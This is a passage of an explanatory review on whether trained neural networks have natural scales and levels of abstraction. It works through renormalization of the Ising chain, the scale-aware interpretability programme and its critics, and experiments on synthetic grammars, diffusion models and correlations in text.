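# Natural scales and levels of abstraction in trained neural networks

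## What is a natural scale in a neural network?

A neural network is a function that computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes on the resulting list. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are called activations. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has its own list of activations. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it, number by number, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this passage is in French", often as a direction in the space of activations.

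Explaining a trained neural network requires choosing how finely to describe it. A description can list billions of weights, thousands of features, or a few groups of features, or it can say roughly what the early and late layers do. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, the choice often depends on what the available tool produces. The question is whether some of these levels of detail belong to the network itself, so that two analysts with different tools would arrive at the same ones.

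A scale is a variable that orders the parts of a description from fine to coarse, such as distance in tokens. A natural scale is a value of that variable determined by the trained network or its data, not by the analyst's settings. A level of abstraction is a description in variables that each summarise many finer ones, and that people can use without going back to the finer ones. In a gas, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions is a natural scale. Temperature and pressure make up a level of abstraction, since an engineer can use them to work out what a piston will do without tracking individual molecules. Finding a natural scale does not guarantee a level of abstraction. For example, a researcher may sort a network's features from large to small, and even find a clear break in the sizes, without learning whether the large ones suffice to predict anything.

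Coarse-graining replaces a fine description with one that has fewer variables, by averaging, grouping or discarding. A cutoff is the point beyond which detail drops out. A network acquires a cutoff in training because its data, size and training time are finite, so it can resolve the structure of the data only down to some fineness. Analysts then impose their own cutoffs, for example by keeping only the directions that account for 95% of the variance, or by choosing the number of dictionary entries in a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary). Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, call the acquired cutoff implicit and the imposed one explicit, and they ask that the explicit cutoff respect the implicit one. A tool may stop at a coarser resolution than the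 network's own, but if it goes finer, it produces distinctions that the network never learned. They offer spectral gaps and directions of very low variance as signs that implicit cutoffs exist, but they describe it as a conjecture that these reflect a hierarchy of features along some natural scale.

### What would count as a sign of one

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly two parts of a text, or two activations, depend on each other at distance r. If the dependence falls off as exp(−r/ξ), the number ξ is a correlation length. The dependence shrinks to 37% of its original value at distance ξ and to less than 1% at 5ξ. Distances can then be called near or far relative to ξ, which is set by the measured dependence rather than chosen by the analyst.

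A spectral gap plays the same role when the scale is an eigenvalue. A covariance matrix can be computed from the activations for many inputs, and its eigenvalues measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, were 9, 8, 7, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented numbers), the drop after the third would be a reason to keep the first three directions and discard the rest. If they were 9, 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8, there would be no better reason to keep three directions than four.

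The remaining sign of a natural scale is a description that stays the same while the resolution changes. If a clustering method returns the same seven groups of features while its threshold rises tenfold, and only then starts to merge them, that is some evidence that the groups exist in the network. This test needs no assumption about the shape of a decay curve or a spectrum. It is also the test most prone to false positives, because the clustering method itself can produce stable groups. An analyst would want to check whether the method also finds them in scrambled activations before trusting the result.

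A power law, in which dependence falls off as r to a fixed negative power, has no characteristic length. With an exponent of −1, dependence halves between 10 and 20 tokens, and also between 1,000 and 2,000. An exponential with ξ = 100 tokens falls by about 10% over the shorter interval and by a factor of 22,000 over the longer one. Someone looking only at the shape of the power law could not tell whether distance was measured in words or chapters. Greenspan and colleagues treat power-law behaviour as a guide to which variable to coarse-grain along, as it is in physics. However, it doesn't indicate the scale at which to stop. A mixture of several exponentials can also look like a power law over a limited range, so a claim either way needs measurements over a wide span of distances.

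### One step of renormalization

Renormalization is a method from physics for coarse-graining a system step by step while tracking how the remaining interactions change. Each step removes the finest variables, then re-expresses what is left in the new, larger unit. The textbook example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). The coupling, K, is a number that measures how strongly neighbouring spins tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K × S), where S is the product of the two spins in each neighbouring pair, summed over all such pairs. A large K corresponds to a low temperature.

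Now drop every second spin. Take three spins in a row and add up the weights for both values of the middle one. The total is 2 cosh(2K) if the outer two agree and 2 if they disagree. If the outer two were direct neighbours with a coupling K', their weights for agreeing and disagreeing would stand in the ratio exp(2K') to 1. So the thinned chain reproduces the statistics of the surviving spins exactly if exp(2K') = cosh(2K), and a little algebra turns this into

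tanh K' = (tanh K)²

What remains is another Ising chain, with half the spins and a weaker coupling.

The same quantity determines the correlation length ξ. The average product of two spins r places apart is (tanh K)^r, which decays exponentially with ξ = −1/ln(tanh K). At K = 1, ξ is 3.67 lattice spacings. After one step, K' is 0.66 and ξ is 1.84 spacings, but each new spacing is twice as long as an old one, so the physical length has not changed. Repeating the step gives the following.

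| Steps taken | Spacing, in original units | Coupling K | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

By the second step, the spacing between surviving spins exceeds the correlation length, and soon after that the spins are nearly independent. The natural scale appears as the range of spacings over which the spins go from correlated to nearly independent. At a critical point, there is no such range, because correlations follow a power law, the correlation length is infinite, and each step leaves the coupling unchanged. The one-dimensional chain has no critical point above zero temperature.

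The same recursion shows what physicists mean by "relevant" and "irrelevant", two words that recur throughout this literature. The step leaves two values of K unchanged, zero and infinity, which are called fixed points. Near zero the rule is roughly K' = K², so a coupling of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. A small departure from K = 0 therefore shrinks toward zero under coarse-graining, and such a direction is called irrelevant. Near infinity, t = exp(−2K) is a convenient measure of disorder, and the rule becomes roughly t' = 2t. A tiny amount of disorder doubles at every step, which makes it relevant.

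Whether a quantity is relevant can depend on the coupling strength K. For example, a weak magnetic field h pulls every spin the same way, and dropping every second spin changes it to about h × (1 + tanh 2K). In a strongly coupled chain the field nearly doubles, so it is relevant. At K = 0 the spins don't interact, so the field on the remaining spins stays the same and is marginal. Greenspan and colleagues apply this idea to networks, where a feature may be relevant for one behaviour or at one resolution and irrelevant for another. Sorting features this way first requires choosing an observable, the measurable behaviour or quantity that the coarse description has to preserve. Dropping every second spin preserves all correlations among the remaining spins but loses all information about the dropped ones, so it would be useless for answering a question about those.

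The chain is also an unusually easy case, because a single number carries all the information from one step to the next. Greenspan and colleagues point out that dropping spins on a two-dimensional grid produces an exact description in which distant spins interact directly. If we delete those long-range interactions, the coarse description no longer preserves the observables exactly. There is little reason to expect a single number to be enough in a language model.

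### Why networks come without a ready-made scale

Distance gives the spins in a crystal a natural ordering. Spins interact mostly with close neighbours, and the relevant distances run from the lattice spacing to the size of the material. *Renormalization Redux*, a post written before the present research programme took shape, mentions both limits and asks what the natural cutoff of a network would be, but leaves the question open. Researchers have proposed many variables that might play the role of distance in a network.

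| Candidate scale | Fine end | Coarse end | What fixes its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the input | adjacent tokens or pixels | whole documents or images | the data and the size of the model's input window |
| Depth | early layers | late layers, on the usual reading | the number of layers the designer chose |
| Eigenvalue | small | large | the matrix the analyst decided to compute |
| Dictionary size | many narrow entries | few broad entries | the analyst |
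| Noise level | little noise | much noise | the designer's noise schedule |
| Amount of training data | much data | little data | whoever assembled the data |

The entry on noise refers to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in stages. Adding noise to a picture wipes out texture first and overall composition last, so the noise level, which is built into the training, orders detail from fine to coarse. Greenspan and colleagues regard diffusion as one of the clearest cases of renormalization-like behaviour in AI, though they consider the parallel incomplete. The entry on data comes from a line of work that treats learning as renormalization run in reverse. Each new batch of data lets a statistical model distinguish possibilities that it previously could not, so more data corresponds to finer resolution.

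None of these has the standing that distance has in physics, mainly because "close" has no single meaning in a network. Two tokens can be close because they are next to each other in the text. Two inputs can be close because they concern the same subject, or because the network's activations for them are similar, and these kinds of closeness need not agree. In a transformer, attention (the operation by which one token's activations take in information from other tokens) can also link two words at opposite ends of a long document in a single layer. In a summary of research on networks as field theories, the physics and AI institute IAIFI says that a network's inputs are arbitrary vectors with no natural spacetime structure. In that research, the renormalization procedure itself generates a notion of locality.

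Another difficulty is that every number in a network is dimensionless. A physicist who doubles the lattice spacing knows from the dimensions of each quantity how to rescale it. Greenspan and colleagues say that no one currently knows what principle should govern the rescaling in a network.

It is somewhat unclear which quantities belong on the list. *Renormalization Redux* counted a network's width, the number of units in a layer, as one of at least three scales of interest, alongside depth and some characteristic scale of the data. Greenspan and colleagues instead treat width, dataset size and dictionary size as control parameters, which help determine what kind of network or dictionary results but do not by themselves give a direction for coarse-graining. Yet their paper also uses a growing dictionary as its example of a tool with adjustable resolution, and describes data quantity as a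 scale when it reviews the work on learning as reverse renormalization. The inconsistency is probably harmless as long as a parameter that changes the resolution of an analysis is understood to be a scale only in the weak sense, since it remains to be shown whether any of its settings is natural.

Greenspan and colleagues suspect that a single natural scale, if there is one, will combine several variables that people can already track. They also warn that the scales in one model may not match. For example, the order of a language model's features by length of text may differ from their order by eigenvalue. They find it encouraging that in physics many different coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. If this were also true of neural networks, a slightly wrong choice of scale would do little damage, but nobody has established that it is.

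### The research programme and its critics

Physicists have compared deep learning with renormalization for more than a decade. The more recent attempt to turn the comparison into a programme for AI safety came largely from PIBBSS, a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. It published a roadmap for the idea on 31 March 2025. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025), a companion call published the same day, proposed viewing different aspects of a network as a complex statistical system. Greenspan, a former high-energy physicist and the organisation's technical director, developed the call with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira.

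In February 2026 she and eleven co-authors, five of them also at Principles of Intelligence and the other six at universities and research institutes, set out the programme at length under the name scale-aware interpretability. It has three aims:

- to find natural scales in networks along which one can coarse-grain features, both during training and while the network runs;
- to work out a principled notion of which features are relevant at a given scale;
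- to support guarantees, "or at least diagnostics", for when fine-grained fluctuations can safely drop out of the description, a property they call separation of scales.

The Greenspan and colleagues paper is a position paper and review with no new experiments. It states that it does not claim networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense, and it leaves both the tools and the guarantee itself to future work. It describes identifying natural scales, the aim that matters most here, as "largely empirical".

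Readers had raised doubts about the roadmap when it appeared, and one commenter made several objections. The commenter wrote that coarse-graining cannot be reversed, since many different fine-grained laws can produce the same coarse one, and that this problem is worst when the fine-grained level is complicated. The commenter also argued that large networks probably go through many abrupt changes in training, so it would be naive to look for the one at which a model turns bad, and that many important changes may not be abrupt. Finally, the commenter said that some architectures look almost designed to defeat this kind of analysis, because full attention mixes information from many scales.

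The reply from the roadmap's side conceded some of these points. It said the goal was to map how descriptions of a network at different resolutions relate, and had never been to run the method backwards. It argued that many coarse-grainings are also possible in solid-state physics, where the method works, and that abrupt changes can be worth classifying even if there are many of them, as with the switch from memorising examples to generalising from them. It also said that long-range dependence in attention would only "change the flavor" of the method. This last answer seems to understate the problem. In the Ising chain, one number K' can capture the whole effect of the dropped spins because the interactions are short-range. In the two-dimensional grid, longer-range interactions appear and one number is no longer enough. The reply did add that much depends on how one measures closeness. A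 measure under which attention looked local would meet the objection, but it has yet to be found.

Another reader, commenting on *Renormalization Redux*, pointed out that spins in a lattice are all alike, whereas the parts of a trained network may have become as different from each other as the tissues of an animal. Suppose someone gave you chemical measurements from every small cube of a tiger, with the positions of the cubes shuffled. The reader asked whether a method from statistical physics could find the tiger's organs as well as its overall thermodynamics. A co-author of the post answered with the example of impurities in a metal. Physicists treat the regular lattice as a background, model the few nearest impurities individually, and average over the distant ones as noise. The co-author hoped to do the same with networks, describing a few specific circuits in detail and treating the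 rest as a statistical background. It is fair to call this a hope, since with a metal, unlike a network, physicists know beforehand what the regular background is.

The roadmap described the data as the coarse end of the scale and the trained network's representation as the fine end. A commenter thought this was backwards, because an image classifier discards detail until only the label is left, and discarding the right detail is what allows it to handle images it has never seen. The reply was that both can be true. Over the course of training, a network starts with a crude picture of its data and adds finer structure. While it processes a single input, each layer can be coarser than the one before, though one may also see the layers as refining the input step by step. Which end is fine therefore depends on the process one follows and on what one means by detail. Such disagreements are hard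 to settle on ordinary text or photographs, because nobody knows the true levels of the data, and easier to settle on artificial data whose levels the experimenter specified in advance.

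## Do networks learn the levels of data whose hierarchy is known?

An experimenter can write down a hierarchy, generate synthetic examples from it and give the network only the examples. Because the true levels are known, analysts can check whether a level they think they have found in the network matches one in the hierarchy. The experimenter can also delete a level to see what changes, and can often compute the best possible predictions to compare with the network's.

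Much of this work uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that each replace one symbol with a short string of symbols. In a toy grammar of English, "sentence" might become "noun phrase, verb phrase", then "noun phrase" might become "article, noun", and "article" might become "the". The grammar is context-free because a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the neighbouring symbols. Writing each replacement below the symbol it replaces gives a tree, with a single root at the top and the tokens as its leaves. Each symbol in the tree summarises the stretch of tokens beneath it, but the network receives only the tokens.

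### Reading the tree out of a transformer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on grammars designed to be hard. The main ones have seven levels, with the root at level 1, the tokens at level 7, and three symbols at every level below the root. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. In the hardest grammar, the median string is 247 tokens long. Because there are only three kinds of token, many different symbols could have produced the same short run. Even someone who knows the rules needs dynamic programming to recover the tree, which means working out which symbols could have produced each short stretch and then combining the short stretches into longer ones.

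The main network was the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers and 86 million parameters) and was trained only to predict the next token. Allen-Zhu and Li then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations used to predict a chosen quantity. For every token in a string, the probe predicted the symbol above it at each level. It could use the last layer's activations at all positions, but the weight on each position could not depend on the string. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the hardest grammar, in percent.

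| Level of the symbol | GPT-2 | GPT-2, relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the tokens) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The second column shows a variant whose attention uses the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. DeBERTa is a model trained to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

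The untrained column is the baseline for the other columns. A probe fitted to a network with random weights still correctly identifies 69% of the symbols just below the root, probably because those symbols cover long stretches in fairly predictable places. Training to predict the next token therefore adds 17 to 25 percentage points at that level, compared with about 50 at level 4. The baseline matters even more for the probes that predict where a symbol's stretch ends. For the largest stretches, these probes are right 99.7% of the time on a trained network and 99.4% on an untrained one, because very few tokens end a stretch that long.

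DeBERTa does better than the next-token models at levels 5 and 4 and much worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this is because a model can fill in a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so it has little need for the top of the tree. If so, the number of levels a network learns depends on its training task as well as its data.

In the next-token models, a narrower probe can also identify a symbol accurately from the token where its stretch ends and at most one token on either side. This makes sense because a model that reads from left to right often cannot identify the symbol before its stretch is over. Levels near the root become readable only in deeper layers, and only later in training. After 2,500 training steps, the probe on plain GPT-2 was right 99.5% of the time just above the tokens. At levels 3 and 2, it reached 60% and 69%, about the same as an untrained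 network on the hardest grammar. After 50,000 steps, these had risen to 84% and 81%. Accuracy at level 5 rose from 84% to 97.5% over the same period, so the network was still improving at the lower levels while it learned the higher ones.

This is good evidence that the activations contain the levels. It is less certain that the network uses them, because a probe can read out information that nothing else in the network depends on. Allen-Zhu and Li find that tokens at the end of one stretch attend strongly to the nearest ends of other stretches, which is what dynamic programming would need. However, they point out that there are exponentially many ways to carry out dynamic programming, and they do not identify the one their models follow. Another of their variants had its attention fixed in advance, as plain averages over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens, and its probe results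 matched those of the variant with relative positions. A probe can apparently read the levels without learned attention, at least if the designer supplies windows of many lengths.

Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with one clear layering to get the cleanest possible result, and they ran each training experiment only once. They do not claim that the result holds for all context-free grammars.

### Removing levels from the data

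A stronger test of whether a network uses the hierarchy is to change the hierarchy and see whether the network's mistakes change with it. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) built a generator for this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. Their tree has four levels of branching, and each symbol produces two below it, so a sequence has 16 tokens. A setting k, from 0 to 4, removes the upper levels. At k = 0, the tree is complete. At k = 2, the generator draws the four symbols at the second level independently, given the root, and then continues as usual. Tokens in the same block of four are still related through the tree, but different blocks share only the root. In general, the blocks are 2^(4−k) tokens long, so k controls the range of the correlations.

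For each k, an exact algorithm called belief propagation computes the best possible guess for any hidden symbol by passing probabilities up and down the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers on data with one value of k to name the root from the 16 tokens, then tested them on data with another value. On the test data, the exact algorithm for the training value of k is no longer the best one and makes systematic mistakes. The transformers matched its accuracy. A network that had learned less or more than the full structure of its training data would not. The transformers' predicted probabilities also came close to the exact ones, including on uniformly random sequences that the generator would not normally produce.

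During training on the complete tree, the network's predictions agreed first with the algorithm that ignores all the intermediate levels, then with algorithms that include more and more of them. The network learned short-range structure first and the longest-range structure last, both when naming the root and when filling in masked tokens. The roadmap's defenders claim that training starts from a crude picture and adds finer structure. For this to hold on tree-shaped data, "crude" would have to mean short-range, because the network adds the larger units later.

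Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one for each level of the data's hierarchy. After training, its attention maps resembled a procedure that merges neighbours first and larger blocks later, roughly one level per layer. This shows that a network whose depth matches the number of levels can lay out the hierarchy this way, but it is weak evidence that a network of a different depth would do the same.

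### How many examples does a hierarchy take?

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which is simple enough that we can answer this question with a formula. Each example is generated from a tree. The root is one of n_c class labels, and the task is to name it. Below it are L levels of rules, and each level has a vocabulary of v symbols. Every label or symbol has m alternative spellings, each a string of s symbols from the next level down. The rules are random, except that no string can spell two symbols. Spellings of the same symbol are called synonyms.

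With n_c = 8, v = 8, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4, an input has 2⁴ = 16 tokens. Its tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 symbols that can each be spelled in four ways, so there are 8 × 4¹⁵, or about 8.6 billion, different inputs. Training would be impractical if the network had to see a fixed share of these. But if it could learn which pairs of tokens are synonyms, it could replace each pair with a single symbol, leaving an easier problem with 8 tokens and 3 levels. Three more rounds would give the label.

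Two pairs that represent the same symbol are synonyms, and they occur equally often with any given class. A learner can therefore group synonyms by how often they occur with each class. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the learner needs just enough examples to detect these correlations.

1. A class has only m spellings, so by chance it favours some symbols at a given position over others. The relative size of this preference is about √(v/m).
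2. Each further level of random rules weakens the preference by a factor of about √m, because the preferences of different symbols partly cancel. By the time it reaches the pairs of tokens at the bottom, the preference is about √(v/m^(L−1)).
3. At a given position there are mv possible pairs, and with n_c classes that makes n_c × m × v combinations to count. With P examples, each combination occurs about P/(n_c m v) times, and the relative error of such a count is about √(n_c m v/P).
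4. The preference stands out when it is at least as large as the error. Setting the two equal, v cancels, and the result is P = n_c m^L.

With the numbers above, P is 8 × 4⁴ = 2,048. With that many examples, each combination of pair and class occurs 8 times on average. Chance moves the count by about √8 = 2.8, and the class's preference moves it by about 0.35 × 8, which is also 2.8. So around 2,000 examples out of 8.6 billion are enough.

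Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed the formula by training networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy. These networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filter at every position. The number of examples needed to bring the error below a tenth of the random-guessing error closely followed n_c m^L, regardless of vocabulary size. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Depth alone was not enough, since deep networks also failed when trained in a regime where their internal features hardly change, even when their architecture matched the tree.

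They also swapped pairs of tokens for synonyms and measured how far a layer's activations moved, relative to the distance between two random inputs. From the second layer on, the movement fell to near zero at the same training-set size at which the network learned the task. Such a layer has coarse-grained its input in the strict sense, because it has discarded which synonym occurred and kept which symbol it stood for. Sensitivity to synonyms at all the higher levels fell at the same training-set size. The levels therefore appear all at once when training-set size varies and the task is classification, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw a gradual climb through the levels over a single training run.

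Networks depend entirely on correlations with the label to learn the hierarchy. According to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), a hierarchy whose synonyms have no correlation with the label is essentially impossible to learn, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the input. A dataset may therefore have a definite level that a network would not learn with any realistic amount of training.

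A similar calculation shows how the amount of data limits the distance over which a network can learn that tokens are related. Two tokens are related through their nearest common ancestor, and the random rules on both branches weaken their correlation. Moving the ancestor up one level weakens it by a factor of about √m on each branch, or m in total. The error in a correlation estimated from P examples shrinks only as 1/√P, so each further level takes about m² times as many examples and makes the distance s times longer. With m = 4 and s = 2, a network needs 16 times as much data to detect correlations at twice the distance. The generator also produces weaker correlations at longer distances, but they can't be distinguished from sampling noise using the training set alone.

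This is a concrete case of what Greenspan and colleagues call an implicit cutoff, in this case on distance. A network trained on too little data captures the small units but not the large ones at the top of the tree, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Adding data moves the cutoff, so it is a property of this network and this training set, and the language itself may have no such limit.

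In the random hierarchy model, the correlation between tokens falls in steps as the distance between them grows, with one step per level, so a researcher could identify the levels from the curve. Garnier-Brun and colleagues report that the steps are not visible in their own model, which has an equally definite tree but makes some rules more probable than others. A smooth decay of correlations in real text would therefore not show that the text has no levels.

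### Noise as a probe of real images and text

All the experiments so far need a known tree. Diffusion models offer a way to look for signs of a tree in data whose hierarchy is unknown. A researcher adds noise to an image up to some time t, on a schedule that leaves nothing of the image by time T. A trained diffusion model then removes the noise, and the researcher compares the new image with the original.

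Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, did this with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. At about T/2, the class suddenly changed. Beyond that point, parts of the old image often survived in a new role. In one example, the shape of a car's headlights became the armrests of a sofa. Sclocchi and colleagues then passed each of 10,000 starting images and its altered version through a separate image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. The similarity of the final outputs dropped sharply around T/2. The similarity in the early layers declined smoothly, and after the transition it was higher than in any other layer. This result contradicts the earlier view that heavy noise preserves only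 an image's large-scale features.

The random hierarchy model accounts for the pattern with a recursion much like the one for the Ising chain. Let p be the average probability that the exact algorithm gives to the correct symbol at one level, and p′ the probability one level up. Averaged over random rules,

p′ = [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)]

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all strings of length s that the rules allow. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is 1/4. Suppose the noise leaves p = 0.35 at the tokens. The recursion gives 0.54 after four levels and 0.97 after ten, so the class is nearly certain. Starting from p = 0.25, it gives 0.14 after four levels and 0.03 after ten, no better than a guess among 32 symbols. The dividing value is about 0.29. Small differences on either side of it grow at every step, which makes the amount of noise a relevant quantity in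 the physicist's sense.

The transition exists only if s × f is less than 1. Most strings are then illegal, and a corrupted symbol can be corrected from its neighbours. If s × f is greater than 1, errors multiply on the way up the hierarchy, and with enough levels any noise destroys the class. Low-level symbols change gradually in either case, because few levels of the recursion lie between them and the tokens.

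A sudden change of class doesn't by itself prove that there is a hierarchy, because a dataset made of a few separate clumps also has a noise level at which samples begin to switch from one clump to another. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) looked for a more specific sign in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*. They marked each token as changed or unchanged after noising and denoising, and measured how strongly the changes at two positions were correlated. When a high-level symbol changes, all the tokens under it tend to change together. In the random hierarchy model, the correlation length of the changes should therefore grow without limit as the noise approaches the level at which the class flips, and shrink again beyond it. In simulations on sequences of 512 tokens, the correlation length rose and fell as predicted. It peaked at a noise level of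 about 0.74, on a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (destroyed). With a process that masks tokens outright, it peaked when about 30% of them were masked.

The table compares this with the same measurement on real data.

| Data | Where the correlated changes peak | Extent at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Random hierarchy model, masking | 0.3 T | the whole sequence, as a power law |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles), masking | 0.6 T | 7 to 8 tokens |
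| ImageNet, added noise | 0.6 to 0.7 T | the whole image, as a power law |

For images, the peak coincides with the change of class. This happens somewhat later than the T/2 of the first study, but the two studies used different diffusion models, so the same fraction of T may not correspond to the same amount of noise. The critical noise level is a reasonable candidate for a natural scale because the data determine it once the noise schedule is fixed. At that level, however, correlations in the model follow a power law, so distance has no natural scale.

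The evidence from real data is weaker than the resemblance suggests. The image measurement divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and seven squares across is too few to distinguish a power law from other kinds of decay. In text, Sclocchi and colleagues take the peak in length as establishing a phase transition. The peak is clear, but at 7 to 8 tokens in passages of 128, it is about the length of a phrase and far shorter than the passage. Wikipedia paragraphs also have no class labels, so Sclocchi and colleagues could not check that anything at the top of a hierarchy flips at 60% masking.

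As a control, they repeated the experiment on a random field whose values correlate over long distances but which has no hidden hierarchy. The correlation length of its changes kept growing until all the original signal was gone, so long-range correlations alone don't produce a peak in the middle. However, the field was continuous and text is not, so a model of discrete tokens without a tree would be a closer comparison.

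Even a perfect match would not settle whether natural data have the same levels as these models. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains that the random hierarchy model assumes every example has a tree of the same shape and no string is ambiguous. Without some limit on ambiguity, random rules typically produce tokens that are nearly independent, and the trace of the hierarchy disappears. English sentences have trees of different shapes and are often ambiguous, and a pronoun may refer to something several sentences back. Sclocchi and colleagues accept that real languages may need models with such dependence on context. They also note that other researchers have decomposed images into components at several scales and found a structure that isn't tree-like.

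Allen-Zhu and Li tried a grammar from real English, derived from a collection of hand-parsed sentences. A network with only 135,000 parameters learned to generate strings that obeyed it about 95% of the time. But the strings were sequences of grammatical categories, such as "plural noun", rather than words, and their average length was 28. Because the task was so easy, the result suggests that English syntax is a small part of what a large language model has to learn. The experiment did not test levels above the sentence.

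### Clusters of examples instead of parts of an input

In a tree model, the hierarchy lies inside each input. It could also lie among the inputs, with similar examples forming groups and those groups forming larger ones. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) models data in which this kind of hierarchy arises without a grammar. Each point in a high-dimensional grid represents one whole input. Two neighbouring points are bonded if the same behaviour works for both, as it might for two slightly different requests for Python code. Brill assumes that bonds form at random, each with probability p, because a general-purpose learner receives its inputs in a format that was not designed for the task.

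Percolation theory describes how random bonds connect points into clusters. When p is small, the points form many separate clusters. Above a threshold, one giant cluster spans the whole grid. Exactly at the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law, and in six or more dimensions the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to 1/k². A little below the threshold, the power law holds only up to a characteristic size, beyond which clusters become exponentially rare. That size is a natural scale in the sense used here, and it grows as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold.

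Raising p only adds bonds, so the clusters at a low value of p sit inside those at a higher value. This nesting gives a hierarchy with p as its scale. For example, requests for sorting routines might sit inside requests for Python, and those inside programming in general. Brill, however, derives the scaling laws at a fixed p, treating the clusters as separate subtasks and making no use of the nesting.

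The model does yield a cutoff that depends on the amount of data. At the threshold, the k-th cluster receives a share of the training examples proportional to 1/k². With 10,000 examples, the clusters beyond roughly the hundredth mostly receive none, and with a million examples the limit is about the thousandth. If the behaviour within each cluster is easy to learn, the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples. Limited network size has a similar effect, because a network that uses its capacity optimally leaves all clusters beyond some rank unlearned. The model therefore predicts that an undertrained network misses the smallest clusters first, whereas in the random hierarchy model, too little data kept the network from learning the largest units.

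Brill tested the scaling laws on simulated percolation data with a simple regression model, so the evidence concerns the mathematics rather than real datasets. The exponents researchers measure in practice don't fit the picture of many clusters well. Brill cites values of around 0.1 as common, while the theory gives an exponent of at least 0.5 for dataset size at the threshold in high dimensions. An exponent as low as 0.1 would instead point to the regime above the threshold, where a single giant cluster dominates the data and there may be few separate groups left to form a hierarchy.

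## How much context does each layer use?

Researchers who build an artificial language decide how far apart related tokens can be, but for ordinary text they have to measure this distance, first in the text and then in the network. Distance in tokens is the easiest candidate scale to work with because measuring it doesn't require choosing a matrix or dictionary. If a layer had a natural length in tokens, an analyst would know how much surrounding text to examine when explaining what the layer does.

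### Correlations in ordinary text

Mutual information measures how much knowing one symbol helps in guessing another. For two symbols r places apart, it is

I(r) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding x at one place and y at the other, p(x) and p(y) are the overall frequencies of the two symbols, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the two places are independent, every ratio is 1 and I(r) is zero. In an alphabet of two equally common letters, if letters r places apart match 75% of the time, their correlation is 0.5 and their mutual information is 0.19 bits. If they match 55% of the time, the correlation is 0.1 and the mutual information is 0.007 bits. When dependence is weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation. Squaring turns an exponential into another exponential and a power law into another power law,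 so either quantity can distinguish exponential from power-law decay.

Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, but it is hard to estimate. Chance coincidences in a finite sample raise the estimate by roughly (V − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits, for V distinct symbols and N sampled pairs. With 10,000 distinct words and a billion pairs, the bias is about 0.07 bits, ten times the true value in the 55% example. An uncorrected curve can therefore level off at long distances while the real dependence is still falling.

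Suppose a correlation halves every 10 tokens. It is then proportional to 2^(−r/10), or exp(−r/14.4), so its correlation length is 10/ln 2 = 14.4 tokens. Another correlation, which halves each time the distance doubles, is proportional to 1/r. The table gives both relative to their values at a distance of 10 tokens.

| Distance in tokens | Halves every 10 tokens | Halves with each doubling of distance |
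|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 80 | 1/128 | 1/8 |
| 160 | 1/32,768 | 1/16 |

The second correlation has no such length. From a distance of 10 tokens, it falls by a factor of e over the next 17 tokens, but from a distance of 1,000, the same fall takes another 1,718.

A text generator with a short memory produces exponential decay. If each token depends only on the one before it, the correlation between tokens shrinks by a fixed factor per token of distance, as in the Ising chain. A generator structured as a tree can produce power-law decay. If every symbol has two symbols below it, tokens at distance r typically have their nearest common ancestor about log₂ r levels up, so the path between them has about 2 log₂ r links. If each link multiplies the correlation by λ, the correlation at distance r scales as λ^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ λ), which is r^(−1.03)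 for λ = 0.7.

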